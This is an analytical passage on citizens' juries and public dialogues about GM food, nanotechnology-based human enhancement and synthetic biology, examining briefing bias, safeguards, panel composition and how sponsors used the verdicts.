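Discussion can also correct a one-sided briefing, depending on who takes part. For *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people one of two articles on a proposed law to limit campaign spending. One presented the law as a question of free speech, and the other as a question of special interests. The articles pushed readers' opinions in different directions. The difference remained when people then talked only with others who had read the same article, but it disappeared in groups that mixed readers of both.

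Consensus conferences normally give every panelist the same background paper, which makes them resemble the unmixed groups. Organisers usually want all panelists to start with the same information, which is reasonable if the paper is balanced. But if the paper leaves something out, nobody on the panel can mention it. An organiser could instead give half the panel a briefing by supporters and the other half a briefing by critics, then let each half explain its briefing to the other.

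The best evidence on the order of presentation comes from mock trials. In *Finishing Strong* (2005), Kristi Costabile and Stanley Klein found that people who read a summary of a trial were more likely to convict when the incriminating evidence came late, apparently because they remembered it better. Their subjects worked individually from a written text, whereas a panel that can call witnesses back for a second day of questions may be less affected by the order. Organisers could easily test this by running two panels with the same witnesses in opposite orders.

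In 2003 Newcastle University researchers, including Wakeford, ran two citizens' juries on GM food, one in Tyneside and one in Hertfordshire. Greenpeace, the food company Unilever, the Co-operative Group and the Consumers' Association shared the cost. *The People's Report on GM Crops* (2003) records that the juries called for a halt to sales of GM food and to plans for growing GM crops commercially. Their agreement makes it less likely that the result was due to chance, but it doesn't rule out bias, because both juries followed the same design.

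A third jury that year reached a different verdict. The Food Standards Agency, a government body that many campaigners considered too friendly to GM food, asked 15 people in Slough whether such food should be available to buy in Britain. A majority said yes. The different sponsor could explain this, but so could the different question, since people can dislike GM food and still think others should be free to buy it.

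None of these studies shows how often a different briefing would have reversed a technology panel's verdict. They suggest that a reversal is most likely when the subject is unfamiliar and every panelist has learned about it from the same source.

### Safeguards

Most organisers appoint a board to check that the process is fair. The Prajateerpu jury's board included a retired chief judge of India's Supreme Court, an official from an aid agency and several local NGOs. It inspected the films beforehand and was satisfied with how the organisers ran the jury. But DFID agreed to join the board and then withdrew before the hearings, and the World Bank declined to take part, so two of the plan's main backers had never approved the films.

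Biksham Gujja of the conservation group WWF suggested that people should raise objections to a jury's membership before it deliberates. This is sensible, because critics who wait for the verdict can look for faults only in juries whose verdicts they dislike. The rule would work best if supporters and opponents both approved the question, the briefing and the list of witnesses in advance, although a sponsor or campaign group that expects to lose could still refuse.

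A board can also protect witnesses. In Britain, campaigners stayed on the list of experts because the rest of the steering committee resisted the two members who wanted them removed. Letting panelists choose their own witnesses gives them some independence from the organisers, but they can only choose people they have heard of. Opposing witnesses can make up for this if they have the time and money to prepare. The German environmental groups took part from the start but could not keep up with the reports. Paying critics for their work would probably have helped more than inviting more of them.

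Published materials let outsiders check a panel after the event. For example, anyone who suspected the Prajateerpu facilitators of leading the jurors could watch them at work in the video archive. Panelists also need to know where their information comes from, and they can't tell when organisers remove the names of sources from a briefing, as the GM Nation? organisers did for the recruited groups.

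The German case shows why all of this may not be enough. A board can approve a balanced set of witnesses for a one-sided question. Panelists need the power to add options and to say that the organisers have asked the wrong question. Jules Pretty, an environmental researcher, observed that juries sometimes modify their task but rarely criticise the institutions and inequalities behind it. The Indian jurors did both, and their organisers welcomed such criticism.

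How strict the safeguards should be depends on what the verdict is for. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, distinguishes panels that "open up" a debate from panels that "close down" one. An organiser who wants to show how a plan looks to people whom officials rarely hear can recruit only those people, provided the report says so, but settling the argument requires a panel that both sides would accept as fair. The Prajateerpu organisers wanted some of both. They deliberately chose jurors from a marginalised group, then presented the result as the people's verdict in an international campaign. Scoones and Thompson warn that such campaigning can undermine trust in the deliberation behind it.

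### What sponsors do with unwelcome verdicts

A sponsor who cannot control a panel can still ignore its verdict. The New South Wales government paid for a citizens' jury on whether to require refundable deposits on drink containers. Goodin and Dryzek report an allegation that the drinks industry, which feared the result, got the state premier to promise beforehand that there would be no new law whatever the jury said.

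Sponsors can also choose how to describe a verdict, as the British organisers did with "qualified support". The president of the parliamentary office that organised the French conference on GM food later published his own conclusions, after "taking all these views into account". Readers could easily have mistaken them for the panel's.

Some sponsors do accept an answer they did not want. In 1999 the health authority in Leicester, England, planned to move acute services out of Glenfield Hospital so that the hospital could specialise in planned care. Opponents collected 150,000 signatures. A citizens' jury met for four days in March 2000 and agreed that one hospital should specialise, but chose a different hospital. The authority followed the jury's advice, which still gave it most of what it wanted. One of the administrators said afterwards that the authority had almost reached an impasse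 and would not have got through it without the jury.

Companies sometimes respond to panels more readily than governments do, because they want to sell things. After the Danish panel of 1992 accepted engineered animals for research on serious diseases but not for intensive farming, the biotechnology company Novo Nordisk shifted its research plans towards work that the public was more likely to approve. The panel had no power over the company, but its verdict was an early sign of which products would meet resistance.

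Levidow concludes that state-sponsored exercises have made governments answer for how they regulate GM crops but have protected the decision to develop them. In his view, real democratic control depends on participation that governments neither sponsor nor welcome. The Indian jury offers some support for this, since it questioned the whole direction of farming policy. But although it was independent of the government, it was still accused of bias, and it had little effect on policy. Voters later removed the state government, partly because of its farming policies, but Kuruganti and colleagues admit that the next government kept much the same approach.

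A sponsor that promises a response in advance is less free to ignore a panel. In Denmark people expected parliament to reply to a consensus conference, though no law required it to. British Columbia went further in 2004, when it asked 160 citizens to recommend a voting system for the province and promised beforehand to hold a referendum on any change they proposed. They proposed a new system, which narrowly failed in the referendum in May 2005.

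## The 2008 American forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement

In March 2008 the organisers of the National Citizens' Technology Forum promised their panelists only that they would circulate the panels' reports as widely as possible. No official had agreed to respond. But the organisers gave the panelists a quiz and long questionnaires before and after the forum, which researchers had rarely done with consensus conferences. The forum therefore offers unusually good evidence on two of the six tests: whether panelists understand the relevant facts, and whether their reasons bear on their verdict.

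The forum was about human enhancement through nanotechnology, which uses materials and devices no more than 100 nanometres across, about a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Some researchers expected nanotechnology to combine with biotechnology, computing and brain science to give people sharper senses, better memories or longer lives. Hardly any such products existed in 2008, so the panelists had even less experience to go on than the panels that judged GM food.

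### A month of study in six cities

A 2003 law required the American government's nanotechnology programme to seek the public's views, through means such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences. The National Science Foundation paid for the forum, which Hamlett, Cobb and Guston organised at universities in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California (*National Citizens' Technology Forum*, 2008).

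Each panelist received a 61-page briefing, which a project manager from the Danish Board of Technology and the head of a Washington nanotechnology project had reviewed. It included six fictional scenes, among them a brain chip that loads information during sleep and a prison without bars. The panels then met in person for a weekend. Over the following weeks, all six panels joined nine two-hour online sessions, where panelists typed questions to each other and to five experts. On a second weekend, each panel wrote a report. Panelists who finished received $500.

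Accounts of the forum give different numbers of participants, mostly because they count at different stages. *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?* (Powell, Colin and colleagues, 2010) reports 352 applicants. The organisers chose 89 of them, but four did not come to the first meeting, according to *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011). That leaves 85, although Powell and colleagues count 86, as does the organisers' brochure quoted in Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement*. Another 12 dropped out or did not complete the second questionnaire, so Hamlett and colleagues report 74 participants, while Cobb compares the answers of at most 73. The people who left tended to be richer and more educated than the rest, so the final group was somewhat closer to the general public than the initial one.

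### What the panelists learned

On the quiz, which had six multiple-choice questions, the panelists averaged 3.97 correct answers before the forum and 5.27 afterwards. Cobb also asked how confident they were in each answer and used this to calculate a second score. A correct answer earned two points if the panelist was very confident and nothing if the panelist admitted guessing, and a confident wrong answer lost a point. On this scale, which runs from −6 to 12, the average rose from 3.72 to 8.96.

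The second score shows more learning because many panelists had started with lucky guesses. If each of the 1.3 extra correct answers replaced a wrong guess, and the panelist was now very confident of it, those answers would account for 2.6 points, about half of the rise. Most of the rest would come from panelists who had already chosen the right answer but had not been sure of it. Their added confidence is a real gain, since a panelist who only guesses that a claim is true can't rely on it in an argument.

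However, the quiz mainly tested vocabulary. Its six questions covered terms such as "nanotechnology," "nanoscience" and "transhumanist" (someone who wants to use technology to overcome human limits). Outside the Wisconsin panel, the share of panelists who knew the last term rose from 56 to 85 percent. A panelist could answer every question correctly without knowing whether a brain implant would be safe, who would regulate it or what it would cost.

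The panelists also answered the same questions twice, so some may have watched for the answers in between. But they received the briefing and took the first quiz before the first meeting, and anyone who read the briefing before the quiz had already begun to learn, which would make the measured gain too small. The quiz shows that people with no training can learn the basic terms of an unfamiliar field in a month. It is much weaker evidence of whether they understood the facts that mattered for their recommendations.

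### Why knowledge did not predict opinion

Cobb expected panelists who knew more to draw on that knowledge when forming their opinions. But neither quiz score explained panelists' opinions after the forum or how those opinions had changed. Cobb concludes, a little more weakly, that knowledge and changes of opinion were "infrequently" linked.

Cobb thinks the most likely reason is that the quiz covered the wrong facts. Knowing what a transhumanist is gives nobody a reason to support or oppose bionic eyes. Interviews with the Madison panel support this explanation. *Beyond Engagement Exercises* (Powell, Delborne and Colin, 2011) quotes a panelist who at first accepted an expert's assurance that scientists were taking care of safety, but became "a lot more cautious" after reading about safety problems on the web. None of the six questions was about safety, so the quiz could not have detected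 this change.

Cobb also considers whether people formed their opinions for reasons other than facts. They probably did in part, but a fact can strongly affect people's opinions without changing the average. For example, two panelists might both learn that an implant could send information directly from one brain to another. One cares most about privacy and turns against the implant, while the other has a paralysed brother who cannot speak and comes to support it. Both have changed their minds because of what they learned, but the changes cancel out, so their quiz scores would not predict support.

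There is a statistical reason too. By the end most panelists had five or six correct answers, so their knowledge varied too little to explain much of the variation in their opinions. The sample was also only 71 people, and a study that size would miss a weak relationship (a true correlation of 0.2, say) about 60 percent of the time.

Cobb's result is therefore a reason not to treat a good quiz score as proof of a reasoned verdict, but it doesn't show that the panelists ignored what they learned. To test whether reasons affected the verdict, the organisers would have needed to ask panelists which considerations they found important and compare the answers with their conclusions, as Niemeyer and colleagues do with their index.

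### Five applications

The questionnaires asked panelists whether they supported five imagined uses of the technology. Cobb gives these percentages, which leave out people who took neither side:

| Application | Oppose, before | Oppose, after | Support, before | Support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that send information from one brain to another | 30 | 51 | 31 | 11 |
| Devices that feed information to the brain during sleep | 27 | 40 | 37 | 26 |
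| Drugs given to prisoners to prevent escapes | 41 | 51 | 34 | 26 |
| Bionic eyes that magnify and zoom | 14 | 36 | 32 | 29 |
| Implants that detect disease early | 1 | 3 | 89 | 89 |

The panelists clearly distinguished between uses. Over a month of study, they grew more opposed to every technology except the disease detector, and the change was statistically significant for the two brain technologies and the bionic eyes. Five of the six panels also recommended funding research on treating disease before research on enhancing healthy people. But Cobb notes that ordinary opinion polls find much the same preference for medical uses, so studying the subject made the panelists firmer about a distinction that other Americans already made.

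The briefing's scenes made some uses of the technology much easier to like than others, even though reviewers had checked that the briefing was balanced and scientists had checked that the scenes were technically plausible. In the scene about the disease detector, a device at home takes blood through a needle that causes no detectable pain and finds cancer before a tumour develops. The scene mentions no false alarms and no diseases that doctors cannot treat. In other scenes, the user of the brain chip becomes unable to sleep without locking their head and neck into a cage, and the prison drugs kill an inmate who goes too far past the boundary. The scenes can't explain the support for disease detection if panelists already held that view, but they may well have increased the opposition to the brain technologies.

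All six panels worried about whether regulation would be effective and wanted the public to receive more information. Some proposed a new agency and others a stronger Food and Drug Administration. Five panels asked for fair access, for safety monitoring with international standards, and for both public and private investment. The panels' agreement is weaker evidence on the fourth test than it looks, because they all read the same briefing, heard the same experts and talked to each other online.

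The panelists wanted the government to do more even though few of them trusted it. After the forum, 28 percent had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that the federal government would protect the public from the risks of nanotechnology, up from 21 percent before. The share with that much confidence in business stayed at 13 percent, while the share with very little confidence in business rose from 44 to 59 percent. This helps explain why the panelists asked for regulation rather than leaving the matter to companies.

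### Did the panelists become more optimistic or less?

North Carolina State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* reported that learning about these technologies had made people more worried. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82 percent before the forum to 66 percent afterwards. But Cobb later reported that the share who thought the benefits would exceed the risks had doubled, from 23 to 46 percent. Hamlett and colleagues had published both results on consecutive pages.

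The wording of the questions may explain part of this. Cobb's 23 and 46 percent come from a question that asked people whether the risks were greater, the benefits were greater, or the two were equal, and also let them say they had no opinion. The phrase "at least somewhat certain" suggests a separate question about how sure people were. Neither Cobb nor Hamlett and colleagues print its wording.

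Both results could also come from a single question if the percentages were calculated with different denominators. Powell and colleagues give percentages for Madison and for the other panels, from which the number of people who chose each answer can be calculated. Before the forum, 20 people thought the benefits were greater, 5 thought the risks were greater, 14 thought they were equal and 47 had no opinion. Afterwards the numbers were 31, 19, 16 and 2.

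| People counted | Benefits greater, before | Benefits greater, after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 20 of 86 (23%) | 31 of 68 (46%) |
| Everyone with an opinion | 20 of 39 (51%) | 31 of 66 (47%) |
| Only those who thought one was greater | 20 of 25 (80%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |

The bottom row is close to the published fall from 82 to 66 percent but doesn't match it exactly, so the published figures still probably come from a separate question. But Hamlett and colleagues did leave out undecided people elsewhere. They write that before the forum 74 percent wanted insurers to pay for most enhancements, whereas Cobb reports 40 percent for insurers, 14 percent for individuals and 46 percent unsure. Forty is 74 percent of the 54 percent who chose either insurers or individuals, so the higher figure leaves out everyone who was unsure.

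Leaving people out can also make a change look smaller. Hamlett and colleagues write that the share of panelists worried about the technology rose from 65 to 80 percent, but this excludes people who at first had no feelings about it. With them included, the share rose from 43 to 79 percent.

The panelists had mostly gone from having no opinion to having one, and they split in both directions. The number who saw greater benefits grew by 11 and the number who saw greater risks by 14, even though fewer people answered the second time. The university could have announced, just as accurately and just as misleadingly, that learning doubled the share of optimists. Cobb found no statistically significant overall shift. The fall in the bottom row also starts from only 25 people, because most panelists had not yet taken a side.

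### Group polarisation

Group polarisation occurs when discussion pushes a group further towards the side that most of its members already favoured. People in the minority hear more arguments against their view than for it, and some give way simply because they are outnumbered. If this had happened at the forum, the panels' final opinions would mostly reflect the majority view on the first day.

Cobb looked for two signs of polarisation in each panel: an average opinion that moved further from the middle of the scale, and a narrower spread of opinions. On the scale for risks and benefits, 2 meant the two were equal and a higher score meant the benefits were greater. The Colorado panel's average rose from 1.8, leaning towards risks, to 2.2, leaning towards benefits, whereas polarisation would have pushed it below 1.8. Only the Arizona panel moved further towards the side it started on, from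 2.1 to 2.3, and that could easily be chance. Four panels became slightly more hopeful, as polarisation predicts, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

The evidence is less clear than Cobb suggests. Cobb writes that at every site but one, opinions became more spread out on how worrying the technology was, but in the table of results the spread grew at one site, shrank at two and stayed the same at three. The numbers were also tiny, with only three people in California expressing a feeling on this question both before and after the forum.

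The answers about the five applications are more convincing. At the start, supporters outnumbered opponents on bionic eyes and on devices that feed information to the brain during sleep, but by the end this had reversed for both. These figures combine all six panels, but Cobb reports that opinion moved in the same direction at nearly every site. People who were just giving in to the majority would have moved toward support.

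Cobb concludes that social pressure did not cause the changes. This conclusion is too strong, because the test can detect only pressure from the initial majority. A persuasive expert or a slanted briefing could have shifted opinion in all six panels in the same direction. Cobb acknowledges that polarisation might be stronger on a subject like stem cells, where people arrive with firm opinions. At this forum, more than half of the participants had no opinion on risks and benefits, so there was often no majority to join.

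The forum had no control group either. Panelists talked to friends and followed the news during the month, and the questionnaires cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the forum. Comparing the panelists with the 260 or so applicants the organisers turned away would have helped, but Cobb did not do this. The organisers could also have given three of the six panels a different briefing, which would have tested directly whether the verdict depended on the briefing.

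### Who sat on the panels

The panels matched the country fairly well by sex and race but not by politics or education. Forty-four percent of panelists were Democrats and 9 percent were Republicans, compared with 36 and 27 percent of Americans. Thirty-one percent had been to graduate school, compared with 9 percent nationally. The organisers tried to attract more non-Democrats, but few applied.

This skew probably affects some findings more than others. Americans of both parties want to catch diseases early. But 64 percent of panelists thought the government should guarantee access to enhancements, and support might well have been lower on a panel with three times as many Republicans.

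The organisers' brochure said the panelists had no previous expertise or experience in nanotechnology, but Powell and colleagues found that 14 of them said they worked for businesses involved in these technologies. The organisers' own rules should have disqualified them. One panelist had an implant based on nanotechnology and another called herself a transhumanist. Christine's *National Citizen's Technology Forum held on nanotechnology* mentions that a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, was also selected. These people may have improved the discussion, but their presence makes the results weaker evidence of what complete beginners can do.

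### What the panelists thought of the forum

About 90 percent of panelists agreed that their panel's report reflected their own preferences, and only 3 percent objected to many of its main points. Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), who had helped to run the California panel, argued in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum* that the forum proved such an exercise could work across the country.

The Madison panelists were more critical in their interviews. Powell and colleagues report that all 13 whose recordings survived had felt heard and comfortable in the face-to-face meetings, but only five said the same of the online sessions without reservation. The online sessions were chaotic, and each panelist could type for only about a sixth of the time. One panelist said that nobody could dominate because there was no conversation to dominate. The people who ran the Madison meetings also conducted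 the interviews, which may have made panelists kinder about those meetings. But in questionnaires across all six panels, the share of panelists who preferred to deliberate face to face rose from 33 percent before the forum to 70 percent afterwards.

The most serious complaint was about limits on what the panels could discuss. In two of the online sessions, panelists raised health, safety and the environment more than 40 times in comments and questions. For example, they asked how factory workers might breathe in tiny particles and where the waste would go. The moderators repeatedly told them that environmental effects and products already on sale were off topic because the forum was about human enhancement. A Native American panelist from Arizona asked what would happen to her people's traditional medicines if the land became polluted, but later gave up trying to explain her concern.

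A moderator has to keep a discussion with more than 70 people under control, and a forum on enhancement can't cover every use of nanotechnology. But enhancement products would also be made in factories and end up as waste. Only three of the six panels raised environmental concerns in their reports, but because of the restriction, this is poor evidence that the other three thought the environment unimportant.

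Some Madison panelists also kept quiet by choice. A journalist who had written about nanotechnology held back to avoid sounding like a know-it-all, and another panelist avoided conflict altogether. Such politeness can make a panel look more united than it is and keep knowledge from panelists who need it.

Few of the Madison panelists expected to influence policy, and several felt they were mainly taking part in an experiment. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* notes that the forum had no formal link to any policy decision, although recruiters had told people it would produce recommendations for policy makers. Scholars from the project did brief a congressional group on nanotechnology in March 2009. Across all six panels, people left feeling more able to take part in politics but slightly less confident that the government would listen to them.

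### Nanotechnology panels in Britain and California

Nanojury UK met in Halifax, in northern England, in 2005. Its backers included Greenpeace, *The Guardian* and a nanotechnology research centre at Cambridge, so neither supporters nor critics of the technology had sole control. The jurors could discuss nanotechnology in general, and they asked for safety tests and plain labels on products containing manufactured nanoparticles. Three years later, the American moderators ruled such concerns off topic. The questions the organisers allowed probably explain the difference between the two sets of recommendations at least as much as differences between British and American citizens do.

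Nick Pidgeon and colleagues tested the national comparison more directly in 2007. They held matching half-day workshops in Cardiff, Wales, and Santa Barbara, California, one in each city on energy and one on health and human enhancement. Participants in both countries talked more about benefits than risks. Views differed more by application than by country, and people in both places were more positive about using nanotechnology for energy than for health and enhancement. The 2008 forum therefore dealt with one of the less popular uses of nanotechnology, and we can infer little from its panelists' growing doubts about brain implants about how they would have judged energy uses such as better solar panels.

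## The British dialogue on synthetic biology

In synthetic biology, scientists apply engineering to living things, designing new biological parts or redesigning existing ones for a particular job. They can alter yeast to make a malaria drug, for example, and may one day build entirely new organisms.

In 2009 two British research funders commissioned a public dialogue on synthetic biology, with support from Sciencewise. One was the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), which had also paid for the 1994 consensus conference on plant biotechnology. The other was the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). As with human enhancement in 2008, there were few products to discuss, but the British organisers left the agenda more open and asked participants what they thought scientists should be considering.

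### Three workshops in four places

The research company TNS-BMRB ran the workshops and reported on them in *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* (2010). It recruited 160 people in London, Newcastle, Edinburgh and Llandudno in north Wales, and divided them into 16 groups of ten. Most groups contained people of similar age and social class, such as professional women under 35 or working-class men over 55. In each place, the company chose one mixed group for its members' attitudes, such as enthusiasm for protecting the environment in London and scepticism about it in Edinburgh.

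*Synthetic biology dialogue interim evaluation report* (Grant and Williams, 2010), an independent evaluation, records 152 people at the first workshop, 138 at the second and 130 at the third. London had the worst attendance: 24 of its 40 recruits came to the last workshop, and only four older men were left in one group.

The first workshop lasted an evening and was about science and technology in general, especially medicine and food. Synthetic biology came up only at the end. The second workshop took a full day, during which participants heard from a scientist and a social scientist, and watched actors present the views of a scientist, a company, a campaign group and a social scientist. They also saw researchers' video diaries of their working lives.

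At the third workshop, also a full day, participants considered four possible uses:

- microbes that make artemisinin, a malaria drug that originally came from a Chinese herb
- microbes that break down plant waste to make fuel
- microbes that people would release to clean up polluted soil or water
- new food crops

Each site discussed three of the four uses, and participants voted with electronic keypads. Based on attendance, at most 106 people could have voted on any one use.

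| Share who thought the use | Medicine | Fuel | Cleaning up pollution | Food and crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was morally acceptable | 4 in 5 | 3 in 4 | Just over half | Just over half |
| was useful for society | 4 in 5 | 3 in 4 | 6 in 10 | 2 in 3 |
| should be encouraged | 4 in 5 | 2 in 3 | 6 in 10 | Just over half |
| was a risk to the environment | 1 in 5 | 2 in 5 | Just over half | About half |
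| was the wrong approach to the problem | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 | Just over 1 in 3 | About 1 in 4 |

The last row is useful because it let people object to the question itself. Many who disliked the clean-up microbes thought the money should go towards preventing pollution.

The participants gave a conditional verdict. None of them called for a moratorium, but they wanted international regulation and independent regulators. They would accept biofuels if producers used only farm waste and did not take land or water from food crops. They were more comfortable with microbes in a closed factory than in a field. They were also more comfortable with using synthetic biology to make a drug than with putting a synthetic device inside a patient.

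### Five questions for scientists

Between the first two workshops, participants talked to friends about synthetic biology and looked at some websites. The organisers asked them to think about the most important issues for scientists and others in the field to consider. They came back with five questions for scientists. The first two were "What is the purpose?" and "Why do you want to do it?" The third was what the scientists would gain, and the last two were "What else is it going to do?" and "How do you know you are right?"

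TNS-BMRB points out that the participants' first questions were mostly about the people doing the research. Participants also cared about the kind of risk a risk assessor would start with, such as the chance that a microbe escapes and harms wildlife. The fourth question covers any side effect, including ones nobody has thought of. The fifth is about what grounds scientists have for their confidence.

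Participants worried that enthusiasm, short contracts and pressure to publish would make researchers overlook problems or play down bad results, though they did not think scientists meant any harm. One said, "The word 'passion' scares me," explaining that passionate people go ahead without thinking about what could happen.

The organisers probably influenced this result by asking what scientists should consider, which invites questions for scientists. If they had asked what regulators should consider, they might have heard more about testing and inspections. But the task doesn't fully explain the concern with motives, because participants had already asked at the first workshop what drove food companies to "mess about" with food.

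The organisers also chose which of the participants' comments to report. Professional women under 35 made up a quarter of the groups but supplied more than a third of the quotations attributed to a group, including several of the most forceful about motives. TNS-BMRB did check its findings at a further workshop with eight participants, who generally agreed with them but thought the presentation had left out global responsibility and the conclusions should have mentioned security.

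### Do people just misunderstand the risks?

Social scientists use the term "deficit model" for the belief that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it. TNS-BMRB interviewed 41 scientists, officials, campaigners and others before the workshops and found that this belief still had some influence among the scientists.

PABE, a European study funded by the European Commission, had already challenged popular beliefs about public attitudes to biotechnology. It ran from 1998 to 2000 in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) reported that focus groups had asked much the same kinds of questions about GM crops as the British participants would later ask about synthetic biology. CORDIS, the EU's research news service, reported in *EU study uncovers myths about public attitudes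 to biotechnology* the study's conclusion that the popular beliefs were "mere myths".

One of these beliefs was that people rejected GM crops out of ignorance. Inf'OGM's *EUROPE* (2002), on a French campaigning website, reports that Brian Wynne thought the conflict came from how institutions handled GM crops rather than from the technology. Claire Marris added that most people were unconvinced by the benefits of the GM products on offer.

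Correct information about genes would answer only some of people's questions, because not all of them come from misunderstanding the risks. A biologist can correct someone who thinks that only GM tomatoes contain genes. But even people who understand the science perfectly may not know who will own the seed or whether a regulator will act when something goes wrong, and a biologist cannot settle these questions for them.

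The deficit model also doesn't easily explain why people object to some uses of a technology and not others. *Biotechnology and the European public* describes a November 1999 survey that found widespread opposition to GM food but support for medical and environmental uses of biotechnology. Someone who knows little about genes knows equally little whether the genes are used in food or in medicine. Sick people may accept a risk they don't understand because they badly need the treatment, but Milne, in *Engineering biology and public*, takes from PABE that the hope of personal benefit is only part of the explanation. The information people can get about medicine and farming also differs, as does their trust in how each is regulated.

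PABE therefore gives good reason to reject the claim that people *merely* misunderstand risk. But it doesn't show that misunderstandings never matter, and focus groups cannot show how common each concern is. People may also give respectable reasons for a dislike they had anyway.

The agreement between PABE and the 2010 dialogue is also less independent than it looks. Wynne had worked on an earlier British study of attitudes to GM food with Phil Macnaghten, a social scientist who later advised TNS-BMRB on the dialogue. Researchers who expect people to talk about institutions may be quicker to notice when they do.

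### Sound judgment or a change of subject?

It makes sense to judge an unfamiliar technology by asking who controls it and who benefits, because the answers bear on its dangers as well as its fairness. Suppose a company wants to keep a tank of microbes next to a village but has not yet designed the microbes, so nobody can list the dangers. The villagers can still ask who profits if the plan works, who bears the losses if the tank leaks, and who has the power to shut it down. If the company would lose money by reporting a leak, leaks are more likely to go unreported, whatever is in the tank.

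Critics reply that questions about motives don't address the technology itself. People who ask only about motives might accept a harmful microbe from an honest scientist and turn down an excellent medicine from a greedy company. If they distrust companies and governments in general, they will give the same answer about every technology, so there is little point in holding a dialogue on each one.

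Several findings from 2010 support the critics. At the first workshop, before they had heard of synthetic biology, participants asked who was behind developments in food and medicine, why they were doing it, and who would win and lose. They then raised the same concerns about synthetic biology. BBSRC and EPSRC (2010) themselves noted that many of the issues applied well beyond this field.

The evaluators, Grant and Williams, observed that the discussion of food failed to engage people with synthetic biology specifically, and that some struggled to tell it apart from GM. One group cited ready meals and Turkey Twizzlers, a processed meat product, as evidence that food regulation did not work, though these are poor evidence about the risks of a new crop. The evaluators also saw people avoid the harder technical issues because they felt they had little to contribute. A social scientist at the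 third workshop pointed out that participants could hardly compare solutions without figures on which cost least or worked best.

Trust can distort judgment as much as distrust can. Some groups discussing the malaria drug cared about its social benefits and the power of corporations but not about how it was made. The film they saw included communities affected by malaria and was the most popular film shown that day. That film may partly explain medicine's high score.

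Distrust explains only part of how participants judged the technology. They worried about profit in both fuel and pollution control, but clearly more of them saw an environmental risk in microbes that would be released than in microbes kept in a factory. This distinction is sensible, because released microbes are hard to recover. Some participants also reasoned well about hazards. One man over 55 doubted that engineered bacteria would die outside the laboratory, because bacteria evolve and live in places where scientists had thought nothing could survive. Others noticed that a gene inserted to stop an organism from spreading might mutate. A narrow majority favoured encouraging even the use in food, which participants trusted least.

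Participants also had reason to ask how scientists knew they were right. Helena Paul and Ricarda Steinbrecher, who sat on the group that oversaw the dialogue, complained in a letter to *New Scientist* (*Synthetic Biology*, 2010) that several scientists who took part had made claims that "bore no relation to current knowledge" and left out the uncertainties. Both are long-standing critics of genetic engineering, so they may have been quick to find fault. But the evaluators also recommended that experts prepare their remarks in advance, to reduce the risk of saying something misleading.

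GM crops offer some further support, because the Danish panel's worry about corporate control has held up much better than the fear that GM food would make people ill. But this is only one technology, so it doesn't show that questions about control usually predict more than questions about safety.

Some researchers have explained public concern by mental shortcuts and emotions, and others by what happens within a particular discussion. In *Understanding Public Responses to Emerging Technologies*, Macnaghten, Davies and Kearnes (2019) argue that these explanations neglect the wider culture, and they look at the stories people use to make sense of something new. Such stories appear throughout the 2010 report, where participants talked about Pandora's box, the revenge of nature, being kept in the dark, and a gap between the haves and have-nots. Macnaghten and Kearnes advised on that report,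 so it is not an independent test of their approach.

Using a familiar story is a mistake only when people don't check whether it fits. Pandora's box is about releasing something that nobody can put back, so it fits a microbe that multiplies in the soil much better than a drug made in a sealed vat. The participants mostly made this distinction themselves. The revenge of nature is less helpful, because people could tell that story about any technology, including vaccines and dams. Being kept in the dark is a claim about what scientists and companies disclose, which outsiders can sometimes check.

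An experiment could distinguish sound judgment from general distrust. Organisers could describe the same microbe to several groups, first varying who owns and inspects it, then varying only its chance of escaping. People who reason well should respond to both changes. If participants respond only to the owner's name, the critics are right. The 2010 dialogue made no such comparison, but participants' different responses to factory and field uses suggest that the critics are at most partly right, and mainly about food.

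### What the research councils did with the questions

Participants mainly wanted the councils to get scientists to think harder about the consequences of their work and to give the public an early say in research funding. In the final questionnaire, 30 of the 124 respondents recommended more communication or engagement with the public, 27 wanted more or better regulation, and 20 wanted the research or its funding to continue or grow.

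That November, the councils' chief executives replied. They promised training for researchers and said they would look into citizens' panels that could discuss an area of research before the councils funded it.

The two research councils did more about the first request than the second. According to BBSRC and EPSRC's *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* (2013), BBSRC began requiring applicants to consider ethical and social issues when they applied for a grant, rather than later. It also put the five questions into a training course. EPSRC commissioned work from Macnaghten and Richard Owen on spotting the risks and benefits of new technologies early, and adopted a policy of "responsible innovation". BBSRC also explored using public input to help design its new grant requirements, but decided this was not practical at the time.

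Scientists now had to think about the public's questions, but the public did not get to judge the answers. A researcher who fills in a section on social issues may think seriously about them or just learn what the funder likes to read. Participants had anticipated this problem, complaining that grant forms already reduced complicated discussions to filling in boxes.

In 2014 the government's research funders launched a £114 million programme called Synthetic Biology for Growth, according to BBSRC (2024). Participants in the dialogue had mostly supported the research, and one had called the £33 million then going to the field "peanuts", so the launch doesn't show that the funders ignored them. But the councils' 2013 account contains no example of a project dropped or redirected because of the dialogue. International regulation, which may have been the participants' biggest concern, was largely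 beyond a research council's power.

Funders now usually use the term "engineering biology", which is broader and includes synthetic biology. Milne describes a later Royal Society dialogue on genetic technologies, in which participants wanted developers to be independent, expert and ethical, and to work for the global good rather than for profit. Questions about motive and gain therefore came up again in a dialogue run by different organisers.

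The UK government's *Engineering biology public trust survey findings* (2024) provides the newest large body of evidence, a survey of 3,000 adults from August 2024. Only about one respondent in ten felt able to explain engineering biology even partially. As in 2010, people were more comfortable with uses in health and energy than in farming and food. They were also comfortable with uses in sustainability, whereas the 2010 participants had been wary of releasing microbes to clean up pollution. The difference may be because "sustainability" covers many uses that involve no release. Milne thinks asking people whether they would be comfortable with a use "only scratches the surface", because it leaves out the systems that create and govern the technology.

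## Public dialogues on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight

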